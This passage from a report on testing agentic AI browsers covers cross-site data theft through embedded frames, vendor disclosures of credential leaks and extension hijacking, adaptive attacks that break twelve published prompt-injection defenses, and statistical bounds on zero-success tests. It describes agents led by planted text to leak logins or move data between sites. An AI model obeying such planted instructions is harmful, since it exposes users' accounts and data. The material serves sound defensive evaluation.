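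Another experiment suggests that how a model learns to handle attacks also matters. The team repeated the pilot's training with the same kind of attacks, but also taught the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's task. The average success rate fell from 19.6% to 4.2% for unseen fixed attacks, and from 40.0% to 27.5% for an attacker that revised its text. PIPETTE combines this kind of check with more varied attacks, so its low success rates can't be attributed to variety alone.

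## What automated tests leave out

Even a varied set of attacks tests only what its makers thought of, so a low attack success rate can be misleading. The testers may never have attacked the weak part of the system, or outside attackers may be better than the model that wrote the test attacks. The trials may also be too few, or too alike, to support the team's conclusion.

### The separation between websites

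An ordinary browser keeps websites apart under a rule called the same-origin policy. If a user has a bank's page and a stranger's page open, the stranger's page can't read or change the bank's. An agent that works across all the user's sites can undo this separation by carrying information from one site to another.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. Four agents read content from other sites when it appeared in a frame within the page: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge ignored such frames but freely read the user's other open tabs. Firefox gave its agent the least content, passing on only the text of the main page after the user clicked a button.

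The researchers carried out a complete cross-site data theft only on Atlas. The other three agents that read embedded frames also met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers had no prompt injection that worked on them. They had not tried to develop a sophisticated one, because they wanted to know what would happen if an injection succeeded. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses, and the other vendors had not replied by publication.

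OpenAI's reason for declining the report suggests that a success rate can't measure safeguards outside the model. Suppose two browsers use the same model, but only one stops the agent from moving data between sites. If the model ignores every planted instruction in the test, both browsers score 0%, because that safeguard matters only when an attack gets past the model.

Testers can close this gap once they know about it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduces a benchmark for it, SOPBench, and concludes that the browser's existing enforcement does not prevent unauthorized data flows between sites when an agent is involved. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes similar failures in several products, which the security firm did not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It adds that many agentic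 browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches, another problem that a test of planted text would not reveal.

### PleaseFix, BioShocking and BragJack

Security companies exposed other parts of these systems during 2026. In March, Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, announced a group of weaknesses called PleaseFix and named Comet among the affected browsers. In August it presented attacks on more products, and Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists five. These findings exposed the agent's access to other sites where the user is logged in.

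Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2025 and January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the issues were still unpatched in August, and Anthropic had classified the reports as "informative". Zenity says that some vendors patched quickly while others treated the behavior as intended. In the talk abstract *PleaseFix*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) calls the openings for attack "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says that vendors rely mainly on the model's safety training to prevent abuse.

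BioShocking exploited a weakness in the model's own safety guardrails. LayerX, another security company, tried it on five browsers and one browser extension, and all six agents leaked login credentials in a controlled test. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, according to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not respond.

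Malicious extensions can hijack an AI agent installed in the same browser, as *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September. Two months earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome that could expose the user's email, documents and calendar to another extension. MUZZLE would not test this route because it lets its attacker write only where an ordinary user of a website could.

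| Disclosure | Date in 2026 | Exposed part | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PleaseFix | March and August | Access to logged-in sites | Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas, Edge |
| BioShocking | June | The model's safety guardrails | Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma, Claude's Chrome extension |
| BragJack | September | The boundary with other extensions | Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome |

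The public record does not show whether the vendors' own tests had covered any of these cases. A vendor may have missed a weakness, or known about it and decided the feature was worth the risk. Where vendors replied that the behavior was intended, the second explanation fits a little better, but they could have reached that view after reading the reports.

The disclosures also have limits as evidence. They all come from demonstrations, which can show that a weakness exists but not how often an attacker would succeed. Zenity and LayerX also have a commercial interest in the problem. Many of the reports date from late 2025 or January 2026, so the vendors have since replaced some of the models involved. A newer model may resist the same planted text, but the agent would still have the same access to the user's accounts unless the vendor changed that too.

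Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* that OpenAI was withdrawing Atlas by July 2026, ten months after launch. Some of its agent features were moving to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Browser Amid Major Changes* (2026). Whether the weaknesses moved with them depends on how OpenAI built the replacements.

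### Scams designed for people

A website can also harm the user without planting an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a cheap pair of boots, and the agent orders them from a fake shop that never ships anything. Because the purchase matches the request, a test that checks for actions contrary to the request would record no attack. A safeguard like Chrome's critic, which compares each action with the user's goal, might well approve the purchase.

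*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, a paper from May 2026, calls this a blind spot. It catalogues 20 attacks, some taken from ordinary web crime and others specific to language models. The researchers built 18 of them, repeated 14 on four major models from several vendors, and report that the attacks worked across the models. They also found that ten familiar web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, once a page could influence the agent.

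The paper's claim that earlier work on agentic browsers looked only at planted instructions is too strong, since *Harness Matters* (2026) cites earlier research on deceptive page design. But existing benchmarks rarely use real scam websites, according to *ScamWorld* (2026). The researchers collected addresses reported by victims, watchdogs and authorities, retrieved the pages from the live web or from archives, and rebuilt them as sites an agent can use. *ScamWorld* cites an estimate that such fraud cost victims $442 billion in one year, with shopping scams the most common type.

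Expanding a collection of planted instructions will produce more planted instructions, so a team that also wants to test agents against convincing fake shops needs seeds for those too.

### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

Sometimes a team tests the right part of the system with attacks that are too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each. Ten were meant to stop planted instructions and two to stop jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defenses had success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

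Meta SecAlign, for example, was trained to resist planted instructions, and its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adaptive search reached 96%. The model also did poorly against the LLMail-Inject attacks.

The researchers ran that search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of an attack, a critic model scored the results, and the search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, for two of the four target models.

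| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
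| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the text around the user's request so that the model keeps to that request. The next four defenses are separate filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any action that appears in both runs as suspicious.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a developer who tested any of these products with that attack on that model would have seen a perfect score whether or not the product worked. PIGuard was the most effective product on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

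Some of the gap between the columns comes from the attempt budget, because the fixed attack used a single template while the search could make many attempts. When the search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, far fewer than 800. The search also had help that an outside attacker might lack, including the filters' confidence scores.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly such a result supports the defense depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) similarly argues that earlier low attack success rates do not establish that agents working from screenshots are robust.

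### Whether people are still the stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, while the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many different people. The researchers expect the search would have done better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

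Automated attackers have since become much stronger, and GPT-Red far outscored people in OpenAI's test. But OpenAI's score for people is probably an average over individual attacks, whereas the 100% in the earlier contest is the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. GPT-Red is very likely better than the typical contestant now, though OpenAI's result doesn't show whether it would beat the combined successes of a few hundred contestants.

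A released product faces many different attackers, and a user can lose money to the one who finds something new. A developer can try to imitate this variety by running several differently trained attacker models, which tend to use different techniques. People who have never seen the developer's test environments could still find attacks that these models miss.

GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than the search from 2025, so a defense that survived only the earlier search has passed an easier test. Later attackers may be stronger still. Published success rates should therefore include the date of the test and the name of the attacker.

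### What a test with no successes can prove

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose each attack independently has probability *p* of working. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3%. The 2.3% figure for Claude Opus 5 in the browser comes from the same calculation.

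Variants of one seed are not independent. If an agent recognizes the trick in the seed, it will probably recognize most of the rewordings, so the fiftieth failure adds little to the first. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to agree. They estimate how many independent interviews the whole survey is worth:

effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

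Here *m* is the number of variants per seed, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two variants from the same seed. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means all the variants of a seed succeed or fail together.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 variants, 50 from each of 20 seeds, and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes from the same seed, the effective number of independent trials is 1,000 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.5, or about 39. If every attack fails, the upper bound on the success rate is near 7.7%, roughly 25 times the 0.3% obtained by treating all 1,000 trials as independent.

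| Variants | Seeds | Correlation | Effective trials | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.5 | 333 | 0.9% |

Writing ten times as many variants of the same seeds barely changes the bound, because with 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 40 however many variants the model writes. Using 200 seeds, with the same total number of variants, lowers the bound to 0.9%.

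The correlation can't be estimated from a test in which every attack fails, because all the results are the same. A team could estimate it from an older version of the agent on which some attacks succeeded, but would have to assume that the newer version behaves similarly. These bounds are also rough because the formula is an approximation. Outsiders can't make even a rough calculation for Chrome or Workspace because their seed counts are not public.

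An upper bound calculated from test results does not cover attacks unlike those in the test, so it does not apply to an attacker who is free to write new ones. AgentDojo's fixed attack failed against undefended GPT-5 Mini in all 80 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 3.8% on its success rate if the scenarios are independent. The adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. The 3.8% bound could still be correct for the fixed attack in similar scenarios.

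### What an incomplete test can still do

Developers often run these tests to find out whether a change made the agent worse, and an incomplete test can still help with that. If five of 1,000 attacks succeeded before an update and 60 succeed after it, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the set leaves out. The team can then investigate the new failures, of which there are at least 55, and start fixing them.

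A set of attacks tests only the parts of the system that those attacks reach. While University of Washington researchers were testing Gemini in Chrome, Google gave it the ability to type into web pages, which it had lacked in their earlier experiments. Attacks written for the older version could all fail as before without testing the new ability.

Developers can also use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the agent can do. Such limits don't depend on anyone predicting how an attack will be worded. Trail of Bits proposes that the browser list every site whose content has entered the agent's conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, and only to the listed site if there were one. If there were two or more, it could send none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model.

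New planted text, however persuasive, would not get around this rule, because the browser would apply it without consulting the model. But the rule would interfere with a lot of ordinary work. For example, an agent that had read about a hotel on two sites could not then book a room. The rule would also fail to stop OpenAI's tax-document attack if the agent used a webmail site, because the malicious email, the documents and the send button are all on that site.

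In another approach, the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside content, so a planted instruction can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left such defenses out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They warn that these defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. A browser agent often can't know its next step until it has seen the page.

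Roesner and Kohlbrenner favor limits of this general kind because a model's behavior is never fully predictable and people tend to ignore warnings or approve them without thinking. They also point out that the limits need care. For instance, ceLLMate relies on websites to supply correct policies. An agent that remembers false information from one site may also repeat it on another, even if nobody planted an instruction.

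Limits enforced outside the model also need testing, but testers can assume that the attacker has already taken over the agent, as in ceLLMate's scripted tests. They then need to try every action the agent can take, and there are far fewer of those than there are texts an attacker could write.
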